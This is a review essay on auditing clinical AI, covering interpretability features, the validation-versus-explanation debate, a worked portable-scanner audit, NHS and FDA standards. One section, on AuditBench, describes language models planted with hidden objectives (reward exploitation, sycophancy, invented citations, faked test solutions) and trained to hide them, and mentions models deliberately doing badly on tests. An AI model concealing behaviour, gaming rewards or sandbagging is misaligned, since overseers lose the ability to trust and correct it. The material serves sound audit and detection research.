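The randomisation test for heat maps can be adapted to features. Wesp and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of BiomedParse with random weights. The autoencoders explained up to 91.5% of the variation in its activity, nearly as much as the 94.1% for the trained model, so good reconstruction is very weak evidence that features reflect what a model has learned. But the features from the untrained network identified anatomy with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65, compared with about 0.91 for the full activity of either trained model.

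The researchers also scored how consistently the best features picked out the same organs. DINOv3 scored 0.36 to 0.71, depending on the autoencoder's settings, while BiomedParse scored 0.04 to 0.39 and the untrained network scored 0.04 to 0.20. The ranges for BiomedParse and the untrained network overlap, although the paper describes the untrained network as well below both trained ones. With poorly chosen settings, a trained medical model can yield features no more coherent than an untrained network's.

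Autoencoders do not capture all of a model's activity. In the triage study, the reconstruction error was about 14% for the Gemma models and 34% for Qwen, while in Renzulli and colleagues' study only 2% of the variation was unexplained. Even that 2% could matter clinically, because an autoencoder can miss a rare disease with almost no increase in error. A feature present in one patient in 1,000 contributes about 1/250 as much variation as an equally strong one present in half of patients. Conversely, DINOv3's autoencoders explained less of its activity than BiomedParse's explained of its own, but identified anatomy better.

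To measure what the reconstruction loses, an auditor can feed the rebuilt activity back into the model and check whether its outputs change, especially for rare conditions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also track the raw activity alongside the features as a precaution.

### Whether the names hold up

A description of a feature may fit the images it was based on but not others. Wesp and colleagues had MedGemma describe the 100 most coherent features of both BiomedParse and DINOv3, then asked a separate run of MedGemma to choose the right description for each feature from five options. It chose correctly for 70 BiomedParse features and 83 DINOv3 features, compared with the 20 expected from guessing. But the second run saw the same images as the first, so the test did not check whether the descriptions would fit new images.

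Even a carefully chosen description of a feature may not be the only one that fits the data. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that feature 3818 responds to formality. They rule out the word "evidence" as the cause because the feature was strongly active for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" (342) but not for "Any evidence of X here?" (68). In all the examples they tabulate, however, the questions that activate the feature strongly begin with "Is" and the others don't, so the feature could be responding to that opening instead. Testing an informal question that begins with "Is", such as "Is the heart big?", and a formal one that doesn't, such as "Does the radiograph demonstrate cardiomegaly?", would help to separate the two explanations. The intervention results would stand under either explanation, but an auditor who relied on the wrong one would warn hospitals about the wrong questions.

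Results on new data are mixed. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied their patterns for disease groups to questions written by patients, the Qwen models kept between 45% and 86% of the above-chance accuracy they had on discharge summaries. When Yeo and colleagues moved their autoencoder from one intensive care database to a later one, excluding patients who appeared in both, its faithfulness score fell only from 0.149 to 0.130. However, that score measures how the features affect predictions, not whether their names are accurate.

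### Simple probes as a rival

Other researchers have found that ordinary probes detect known properties better than sparse autoencoders do, and that simpler methods also steer models better. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge this, and their own detection results are consistent with it. A probe that used all of a model's internal numbers reached an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the 11 models, about as good as the best single feature or better.

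They reply that a probe only returns a score, whereas staff can name a feature and watch it word by word as the model writes. Contrary to the earlier work, they also report that patterns built from features steered their models better than the difference in average activity between two groups of notes. That comparison covers one task, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

If an auditor already suspects a shortcut, a probe followed by an intervention takes less work than a sparse autoencoder and is probably more accurate. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Renzulli and colleagues mention earlier work that used them to expose biases in the training data of melanoma detectors, and Sadanandan and Behzadan found feature 3818 without labelling any questions as formal or casual.

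## Whether an audit must establish the basis of outputs

Finding out what a model's outputs are based on takes time, skill and often white-box access, and the answer may still be incomplete. Some specialists think an audit can skip this step. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this position the "Validation View", which holds that a tool may not need explaining if it is accurate and reliable enough. The opposing position is the "Explanation View".

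### The argument from validation

The case against requiring the basis has three premises:

1. Medicine accepts treatments whose mechanism nobody knows if trials show that they help.
2. Current methods can't reliably explain why a model gave a particular output.
3. Insisting on explanations anyway pushes hospitals towards less accurate models.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) set out the argument that auditors should rely on rigorous validation, but they reject it. They trace the argument's comparison with accepted treatments to a 2021 paper by McCoy and colleagues, and some of its doubts about explanations to a paper by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam from the same year.

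The first premise is true of many drugs, including lithium. Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took supplements meant to protect them developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group.

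The second premise has good evidence behind it, such as the trial in which clinicians followed a biased model despite heat maps that should have warned them. Rudin (2018) also argues, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that a separate explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a doctor can't tell whether the current patient is in the other 10%. Babic and colleagues call the resulting false sense of insight "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

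But this premise is about explaining individual outputs to clinicians, and an auditor can investigate the basis of a model's outputs in other ways. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, swapped side markers to show that their networks relied on them. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept, as Cinà and colleagues report, that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems. Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner also helped to write the medical algorithmic audit, which counts a correct output as an error if a flawed process produced it. So these critics of explanations at the bedside don't oppose audits that look for the basis of a model's outputs.

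Cinà and colleagues also argue that a hospital need not choose between validation and explanation, since it can require both. That is right in principle, but a hospital with money for only one more test still has to choose.

### The argument from untested conditions

Supporters of the Explanation View argue that testing is limited because a model that relies on a shortcut passes wherever the shortcut works and fails elsewhere. An auditor can predict this failure by knowing what the model relies on, but not from test results alone.

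Liu and colleagues give two reasons why such failures are hard to foresee. A model's outputs become less predictable the more a patient differs from those in the training data, but medical data are so complex that auditors often can't tell which patients differ. Models also make different mistakes from people. Failures of perception, such as overlooking a faint finding or missing a second abnormality after spotting the first, cause 60% to 70% of human errors in medical imaging. A model processes the whole image even after detecting one abnormality, so a radiologist's sense of which cases are difficult may be a poor guide to where the model will fail.

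Knowing the basis of a model's outputs can also make testing more efficient. Suppose hospitals differ in ten ways that might affect the model, such as the scanner and the patient's position, with two options for each. There are 1,024 combinations, so 5,000 test patients provide only about five per combination. If experiments show that only the scanner affects the output, the auditor can compare the two scanners using about 2,500 patients per scanner.

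In the best-known example, the asthma rule, researchers could read the rule and reject it without harming anyone. Supporters of validation can reply that nobody had validated using the rule to decide which patients to send home, but testing that use would have been unethical.

The argument from untested conditions is weakened because auditors can seldom list everything a model depends on, so they may find one shortcut and miss another. It is also unclear how often knowing the basis of a model's outputs predicts failures that testing at more hospitals would miss. The famous cases can't settle this, because researchers published them after finding a problem, sometimes through external validation or a review of errors.

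### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Liu and colleagues point out that a drug has the same chemical structure for every patient, and that the variation lies in how patients respond. A model's output, by contrast, changes with the details of each patient's data. Because the model can't use medical knowledge or common sense to distinguish a difference caused by disease from one caused by the scanner, it may give two patients with the same illness different recommendations for no medical reason.

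This difference alone justifies only more testing, and Liu and colleagues want auditors to measure performance across a range of relevant features. It justifies finding the basis of a model's outputs only if there are too many features to test and auditors need to know which ones matter. That is often true of images and free text, but less often of a score with six inputs.

The comparison with drugs also gives some support to the Explanation View. Doctors don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body. They can therefore expect trouble in a patient with failing kidneys and check the lithium level in the blood. Similarly, an auditor who knows that a model depends on the scanner can anticipate problems without knowing how the model processes the image.

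Even a well-understood drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and in the right patients. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model likewise needs a defined use, performance thresholds, known limits and a monitoring plan. The paper applies this to IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic eye disease. The FDA approved IDx-DR after an observational trial in which it had to exceed 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity. Earlier reports had put eye specialists' sensitivity at 33% to 73% under similar conditions. But the trial didn't test whether patients saw a specialist sooner or had less disease progression.

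Someone who wants to treat models like drugs should therefore ask for trials of patient outcomes, which few AI devices have had. Accurate tools can still fail in trials. McCradden and colleagues cite systematic reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials were not shown to be better than standard care.

Trials are also slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice. Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial. This could save money, but plausibility can mislead, as it did the surgeons who favoured radical mastectomy, and developers might discard models that work for reasons nobody understands yet.

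### Models simple enough to read

Rudin takes a third position, that developers should use models whose computation people can read for high-stakes decisions, so that nobody has to choose between trusting a black box and trusting a separate explanation of it. She discusses a possible rule against deploying a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists, and a weaker rule that would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

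One of the methods she describes searches for a short list of if-then rules that minimises this quantity:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases, so it leaves out a rule that corrects 50 cases in 10,000. Leaving that rule out may do no harm, because the rule might fit only chance patterns in the training data, but it could also lead to 50 more errors in the next 10,000 patients.

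Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She suspects that many different models, which she calls the Rashomon set, usually fit a limited dataset about equally well. If this set is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple model. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. The evidence varies with the kind of data.

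Her case is strongest for tabular data, where people have already reduced the records to meaningful measurements. When she compared algorithms for predicting failures in New York's electrical grid on a fixed dataset, they differed in performance by at most 1%. Her team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. In criminal justice, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. In medicine, Cinà and colleagues cite a readable stroke model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods, and the readable pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues slightly outperformed a random forest. But the type of readable model matters, since neural networks clearly beat logistic regression on one of the older pneumonia datasets.

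Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains for images. Her alternative is a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, called prototypes, and adds up the weighted similarities. It might classify a bird as a sparrow partly because its head resembles a sparrow's head in a training image. She reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on, but her example is birds, not X-rays. They are also only partly readable, because a deep network still calculates the similarity. A radiologist could see that the model had matched two shadows but not what made them similar. The radiologist would still recognize a shortcut immediately if a prototype showed a metal token.

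Rudin gives no example of a readable language model, and her paper predates the models that now answer clinical questions. The closest example is the grid project, where the data included free-text repair tickets and the most accurate predictors were simple models with meaningful features. A hospital could likewise extract facts from its notes and feed them into a readable score, but if a language model did the extraction, that step would remain unreadable. Her claim has no support for open-ended advice. A chain of thought is readable, but it can leave out what influenced the answer.

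*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes inference opacity, when experts can't say why an input led to an output, from training opacity, when they can't say how the training data produced the model. Readable rules remove inference opacity but not necessarily training opacity. Rudin notes that a small change to the data can yield a completely different model that is equally accurate. Doctors therefore shouldn't take the rules as an account of how the disease works.

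A small loss of accuracy could be worth accepting if readable models helped doctors catch mistakes. Suppose a black box is wrong for 8 patients in 100 and doctors notice 1 of the errors, while a readable model is wrong for 9 and doctors notice 3. The readable model then leaves 6 errors unnoticed instead of 7. Whether doctors would notice more errors needs testing. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends comparing users' performance with and without explanations while keeping the predictions the same. Comparing two models would require a trial of each with the doctors who use it.

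### Two imagined models

Suppose a randomised trial at 20 hospitals shows that a sepsis alarm reduces deaths from 10% to 9%. An auditor then finds that the alarm gives higher scores to patients in low-numbered beds. Bed number is informative, absurd as that looks, because all 20 hospitals put their sickest patients near the nurses' station and number the beds from there.

A hospital that treats 10,000 such patients a year could expect about 100 more deaths a year if it turned the alarm off, so it should keep the alarm on. But it should retest the alarm before renumbering its beds, and a hospital with a different layout shouldn't rely on the trial. A supporter of validation would agree that the trial applies only to similar conditions, but without the auditor's discovery, nobody would have thought to include bed numbers among them.

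Suppose a one-page score adds points for age, low blood pressure, rapid breathing and high lactate, and recommends a large volume of intravenous fluid above a threshold. Every item makes sense, and a doctor can check the sum in seconds, but nobody has tested the score. The threshold could be wrong, the fluid could harm patients with heart failure, or doctors might do just as well without the score. A hospital has no good reason to adopt it before testing it.

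A sensible basis for a model's outputs can't replace proof of benefit. Such proof can justify using a model even when the basis is strange, and knowing the basis helps to establish where the proof applies. Most real models have neither an outcome trial nor a known basis. A strange dependence matters more in these models because there is no evidence of benefit to outweigh it.

In the student essay *Beyond Explainability: The Ethical Imperative for Validated and Interpretable Clinical AI*, Hackstadt (2026) proposes a similar order of priorities. Regulators would first require rigorous validation, then favour readable models, and would limit post hoc explanations to audits of a model's overall behaviour. Where a black box is more accurate, hospitals could choose between it and a readable model.

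### Reasons owed to patients and clinicians

Some people argue that patients are owed reasons for decisions about their care, however accurate the model is. Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, expect that doctors will have at least a provisional duty to follow AI systems that become more accurate than doctors. If doctors can't understand how such a system produced its output, they will struggle to discuss that output with patients. Hackstadt concludes that patients then can't give fully informed consent. That seems too strong, because patients can consent to lithium without knowing how it works if they understand its likely benefits and risks.

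The argument is more convincing when a hospital wants to stop treatment against a family's wishes. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that these disputes often stem in part from poor communication about what doctors expect to happen and whether they are stopping treatment because it can't work or because resources are scarce. Greater accuracy may partly make up for a prediction being opaque, but it doesn't show the family which reason applies.

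Suppose a model gives a patient a 2% chance of survival, and an auditor accurately shows her family every internal feature that contributed to the score. The family still wouldn't know whether stopping treatment was right. They would learn more from the medical facts the hospital used, which they could correct, from the outcomes of similar patients, and from an honest statement of how the hospital weighs a small chance of survival against suffering and cost. A doctor can provide all of this without knowing the model's mechanism.

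But the basis of a prediction still matters if it makes those reasons false. The model may have learned from patients who died because their doctors stopped treatment, or it may give lower scores to uninsured patients. A doctor could then sincerely tell the family that treatment can't work when the prediction partly reflects earlier decisions to stop treatment or the patient's lack of insurance. The family doesn't need to see the model's computation, but someone should have checked for such influences.

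Clinicians' preferences are an uncertain guide to what they need. *To explain or not to explain?* describes the view that clinicians care more about using information from trustworthy sources than about fully understanding how it was produced. McCradden and colleagues cite research in which clinicians often felt no need to know how a model reached its predictions but held inaccurate beliefs about what it could do.

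### Which premises are empirical

Researchers could settle several of these disagreements with evidence. To test whether knowing the basis of a model's outputs helps predict its failures, one team of auditors could examine the model before it moves to new hospitals and write down where they expect it to fail there. A second team could make predictions from validation results alone.

| Premise | Type | What bears on it |
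|---|---|---|
| Medicine uses effective treatments that it doesn't understand | Empirical | Well established for drugs such as lithium |
| Medicine should accept AI on the same terms | Value judgement | Depends partly on whether AI fails less predictably than drugs do |
| An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere | Logical | The size of the error is empirical |
| Explanations don't help clinicians catch errors | Empirical | The pneumonia trial found no clear benefit from heat maps, but couldn't rule one out |
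| Knowing the basis predicts failures that wider testing misses | Empirical | Individual cases, but no measured rate |
| Readable models are as accurate as black boxes | Empirical | Good evidence for tabular data, limited for images, none for open-ended language |
| Patients are owed reasons | Moral | Which information helps them understand or challenge a decision is empirical |

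## Turning interpretability results into audit evidence

A hospital needs to know which patients the model will misjudge and how often. An audit that finds an internal feature with a worrying name needs several more tests before it can report this. Sadanandan and Behzadan ran most of these tests for feature 3818, which responded to the wording of questions about X-rays. The steps are easier to follow in a simpler case about portable scanners, which is invented, as are all its numbers.

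### The portable scanner

An auditor examines a model that estimates the probability of pneumonia for each chest X-ray and flags those above 50%. The auditor uses a sparse autoencoder and finds that the images that most strongly activate one feature, number 212, nearly all come from portable scanners, which staff wheel to patients too ill to leave their beds. In the training data, these patients had pneumonia more often than people who walked to the X-ray department, so the model could have learned to treat a portable image as a sign of the disease. The auditor records the suspicion that the model raises its score for portable images regardless of how the lungs look.

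The auditor has to test the feature's name, "portable scanner", on images that weren't used to choose it. In 400 images from another hospital, the auditor finds the feature active in 184 of 200 from portable scanners and 14 of 200 from fixed scanners. But portable images also often show tubes and wires, and the X-rays usually pass through the patient from front to back instead of back to front. Among the fixed-scanner images, the feature is active in only 4 of 40 that show tubes or wires and 3 of 40 taken from front to back, so neither property explains the feature's activity well.

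The auditor next removes feature 212 while the model processes 200 portable images of patients without pneumonia. The average predicted probability of pneumonia falls from 46% to 31%. As a control, the auditor also removes 100 random features of similar strength, one at a time, and none lowers the average by more than 3 percentage points. If feature 212 were no different from the others, it would have the largest effect of the 101 only about 1% of the time.

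Sadanandan and Behzadan used a weaker control, a single feature with average activity similar to that of feature 3818. Setting the control feature to zero barely changed the share of questions with contradictory answers (15.4%, against 15.6% before). Setting feature 3818 to zero lowered the share to 10.8%, while setting the five other features that best predicted changed answers to zero together lowered it to 14.1%. These results make it unlikely that the effect of feature 3818 is a fluke, but one matched feature can't show how much the effects of random features vary.

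So far the auditor knows only that the feature changes the score. Before looking at any more diagnoses, the auditor predicts which patients the model will misjudge. The model flagged 60 of the 200 patients without pneumonia, but only 24 after the auditor removed the feature. The auditor therefore expects portable imaging to add about 18 false alarms for every 100 such patients. If the feature had only moved scores from 5% to 10%, no patient would have crossed the threshold, and the auditor would have reported a dependence with no known effect on patients.

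To check the prediction, the auditor collects 1,000 later patients in whom doctors ruled out pneumonia by other means, such as a CT scan. The model flags 84 of the 300 patients imaged at the bedside with portable scanners (28%) and 70 of the 700 imaged on fixed scanners (10%). The difference is 18 points (95% confidence interval roughly 12 to 24). But bedside patients are also sicker, and fluid from heart failure can look like pneumonia. A fairer comparison uses patients X-rayed on both kinds of scanner on the same day. Of 40 such patients without pneumonia, the model flags eight only on the portable image and one only on the fixed one. If the scanner made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

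The auditor should also look for missed cases. A model that treats a portable image as evidence for pneumonia may treat a fixed-scanner image as evidence against it, and so miss the disease in patients who walk in.

The auditor then records the hazard. Patients imaged at the bedside may receive antibiotics they don't need while doctors overlook the real cause of their symptoms. A hospital that takes 50 portable X-rays of patients without pneumonia each day can expect about nine extra false alarms a day.

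Liu and colleagues suggest fixing the model by retraining it on more examples of the cases it gets wrong, giving those cases more weight, or simulating new ones. Deleting feature 212 while the model runs would be quicker, but it would also lower the scores of bedside patients who do have pneumonia. The retest therefore has to count missed cases as well as false alarms, and it needs new patients. If the retrained model flags 13% of bedside patients without pneumonia and 11% of the others, and catches 178 of 200 patients with pneumonia, compared with 180 before, that is good evidence that the fix worked. Finding that feature 212 had become inactive would be much weaker evidence, because the retrained model might carry the same information in another feature.

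Sadanandan and Behzadan retested their fix, which sets feature 3818 to zero, on X-rays from a Spanish hospital. It cut the share of questions with contradictory answers from 42.4% to 33.8%, a reduction of about a fifth, compared with almost a third on the original American data. They didn't measure whether the fix changed the balance between false positives and false negatives, which a hospital would need to know.

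An auditor who has to stop early can still report something, as long as the claim matches the last step completed.

| Last step completed | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|
| The name fits new images | The model registers whether an image is portable |
| Removing the feature has more effect than removing random ones | This information raises the pneumonia score |
| The prediction holds in real patients | The model raises more false alarms at the bedside |
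| The retest succeeds in fresh patients | The fix removed most of the extra false alarms |

### What a clean result is worth

One confirmed dependence of this kind is enough to refute the claim that the model works for bedside patients, but the hospital may still be able to use the model on fixed-scanner images.

An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because either the model has no serious fault or the auditors missed it. If p is the chance of a fault before the audit, d is the audit's detection rate, and auditors never report a fault in a sound model, then

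chance of a fault after a clean audit = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If the chance of a fault before the audit is 30%, a clean audit lowers that chance to 4% with a 90% detection rate, to 18% with a 50% rate, and only to 28% with a 10% rate. A hospital that doesn't know the detection rate can't tell which of these results applies.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, hope that studying a model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a model that might pander to a user's politics. They argue that if a classifier couldn't tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. But a classifier's failure to find information is weak evidence that the information is missing, as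 the triage results for Qwen3-8B showed.

### Planting faults to measure the detection rate

Auditors can measure their detection rate on models in which someone else has planted a fault, provided they don't know what the fault is. Anthropic held such an exercise in 2025, using a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. That result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and the exercise covered only one fault. The teams also couldn't repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

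Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with a language model. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to disclose it. Some of the behaviours would worry a hospital, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or inventing citations, though the invented citations here were about AI safety. The automated auditor investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

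The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied passages for the target model to continue. Tools that read or changed the model's internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but lowered it by three to four points on models trained more thoroughly to hide their behaviour. For one version that was sceptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, while the best prompting tools reached 15. For a version that faked solutions to programming tests, the autoencoder found features for programming problems, but the auditor failed to work out what they meant.

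These rates are hard to apply to a real audit. All 56 models had a planted fault, so the study can't show how often the auditor would report a fault in a sound model. The auditor could also make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending only on how the researchers had trained the models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also leaves open whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours would help as much with natural ones.

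Sometimes a model does not have the fault that was planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller base model. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only seven passed. If auditors found five faults in such a set, their detection rate would be 38% of all 13 models but 71% of the seven that passed.

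Adebayo and colleagues did something similar in medicine when they planted hospital tags in hand X-rays, but they tested heat maps rather than whole audits. The pneumonia developer could extend the idea by training 20 copies of the model, ten of them on data in which nearly every portable image shows pneumonia. The developer would confirm that these ten rely on the scanner and the other ten don't, then give all 20 to auditors who don't know which is which. If the auditors found eight of the ten faulty models, the estimated detection rate would be between 44% and 97%. The share of the other ten that they wrongly flagged would give an estimate of the false alarm rate. These results would apply only to faults like this one, so a fuller test would also plant subtler ones, such as a dependence on image sharpness.

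### How much access auditors need

An auditor can't remove feature 212 without white-box access, which hospitals rarely get because developers protect their intellectual property. Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases, and want developers to provide a web portal or similar connection for this. Casper and colleagues disagree. They distinguish five kinds of access, which the table applies to the invented example.

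| Access | What the auditor can do | Use in the portable-scanner case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit cases and see outputs | Compare error rates by scanner; test the same patients on both |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as selected activity | Test whether a probe can recognise portable images |
| De facto white-box | Run any test on the internals, but not copy the parameters | Find feature 212 and remove it |
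| White-box | Inspect, change and copy the whole model | The same, on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | See training data, code, documents and the developer's own tests | Count how many portable images in the training data showed pneumonia |

Casper and colleagues point out that a model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so black-box auditors find only the problems they think to look for. A developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs for those cases without correcting the flaw. Black-box auditors also can't test a model separately from a filter that screens its outputs, and they learn little about how to repair what they find. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the outputs show how the system would behave in practice, but leaves open when auditors need more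 access.

For clinical classifiers, Liu and colleagues seem mostly right. In the invented case, all the evidence of harm to patients came from black-box tests. The feature raised the suspicion, but a radiologist reading through the false alarms might have raised it too. AuditBench partly supports this view, since its best tools didn't need the model's internals. But one of them forces the model to begin its reply with chosen words, which a commercial product may not allow.

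The case for deeper access is stronger for language models. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 exercise in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. For a pneumonia classifier, outside-the-box access may be more useful than white-box access, because a count of portable images by diagnosis could have revealed the danger before anyone ran the model. Liu and colleagues also ask developers for a description of the training data, so the two papers differ less than they first seem to. Casper and colleagues want audit reports to state what access the auditors had, which would help a hospital judge how much to trust a clean result.

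Developers can give auditors deeper access without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues describe remote connections that let auditors run tests on the developer's servers. In one version, auditors write their tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. This isn't perfectly secure, because an auditor could reconstruct the parameters from some combinations of the model's internal values. Someone therefore has to settle disputes over particular requests. Developers can also host auditors in a secure room on site, much as nuclear facilities admit international inspectors. Contracts can add confidentiality terms, and the law can bar conflicts of interest, as it does for financial auditors in the United States.

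Casper and colleagues say much less about patient data, but the mock-data arrangement would suit a hospital too. An auditor could write tests on made-up records, and the hospital could run them on real ones and release only the counts. But a very small count can identify a patient, so a hospital might withhold results for rare groups, which are often the groups an auditor most needs to check.

### The NHS safety standards

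In England, the portable-scanner hazard would be documented under two standards for health software, which date from 2009 and are described in NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, who must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other care organisations that use the software. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report as evidence that a supplier meets DCB0129. The hazard log records each hazard with its controls and the supporting evidence. The safety case gives the supplier's argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. The pneumonia developer would log the scanner hazard and the retraining, while each hospital would log how often it takes portable images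 and what staff do about the false alarms.

The standards have limited legal force. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is legally required, but according to the national review, health and care bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow a stricter duty that can also cover IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future versions to use these powers.

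The current versions of the standards date from 2018, and NHS England accepts that they don't deal adequately with AI. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 named AI governance as a gap. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes filling part of the gap by adding explanations to the documents that the standards already require. It sets five checkpoints, at hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, release and post-release monitoring. During hazard identification, for example, a developer would use average Shapley values to see which inputs a model relies on and enter any worrying pattern in the hazard log. After release, staff would watch for changes in the explanations.

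Nobody had tried the framework in a live NHS setting when Gigiu published it in November 2025. He illustrates it with a simulated sepsis model. Shapley values show that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so the developer logs a risk that the model will miss unusual cases. After retraining, the Shapley values are better balanced, and explanations of individual predictions match what doctors would expect. The developer adds these results to the safety case.

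The example gives no count of missed sepsis cases before or after the retraining. In terms of the portable-scanner case, the developer named a suspected dependence and went straight to the fix, without predicting which patients the model would miss or checking real ones. The retest uses the same kind of explanation that raised the concern, so it would pass a model that had become more plausible but no safer. Gigiu says that explanations should support performance testing, not replace it, and that methods such as SHAP can give unstable results. A safety officer could therefore accept an explanation as a reason to open an entry in the hazard log, but close the entry only after a retest on patients.

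## Standards for clinical use

Whether developers must show a regulator any of this evidence depends on the country and the product. Rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all cover intended use and performance, but they require much less information about what a model's outputs are based on. US policy is least settled for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content and can respond to almost anything a user types.

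### The FDA discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. FDA says that it proposes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

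According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA sees reason to treat generative AI-enabled medical devices differently because they accept open-ended inputs, give variable outputs, and can change whenever someone updates the model, its instructions or the way it retrieves documents.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices begins with a grid that rates risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which has four levels: giving information that doesn't direct anyone, such as a heart risk score; giving information that directs action; acting under a clinician's supervision; and acting fully autonomously. The second is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, but telling someone whether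 chest pain needs emergency care is high risk, though the software only gives information in both cases. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. These examples appear in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by a consultancy that prepares device applications.

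A developer can't move a product down the grid by adding "talk to your doctor" to advice that directs action. FDA would also judge a chatbot on realistic conversations, because a conversation that starts with general information may end with instructions. It also counts excessive caution as harmful because needless referrals can lead to unnecessary care, anxiety and a loss of trust (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026).

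The grid accounts for the basis of outputs indirectly. A device that only reports a measurement doesn't recommend any action, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that FDA may still consider it a significant risk if users can't independently judge whether the measurement is correct. FDA is also considering whether the same output is riskier when patients use it than when clinicians do, because patients are less able to assess it. Arnold & Porter connects this with the existing test for decision support software, under which professionals must be able to review the basis of a recommendation. But here FDA is asking what the user knows, and a knowledgeable user may recognise a wrong answer without learning what produced it.

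Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grid doesn't help a developer work out whether a product is a medical device. FDA also doesn't say how the grid relates to the three risk classes in current device law, or how much evidence each part of the grid requires, so a company can place its product on the grid without learning what it has to prove.

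### Ten things to test

No one can test every question a user might ask, so FDA's approach is to sample the abilities that the job requires, roughly as medical schools and licensing boards do when they assess doctors. Testers would examine the finished device with its instructions, filters and document search, because a good score for the underlying model wouldn't show that a product built on it works. They would begin with benchmarks, choosing from ten elements according to the device's intended use and risk. The table adapts Innolitics' list.

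| Group | Element | Examples of what testers would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | How soon the device escalates as a case develops; advice that is too reassuring or too cautious |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Attempts to trick the device; long conversations that drift; needless refusals |
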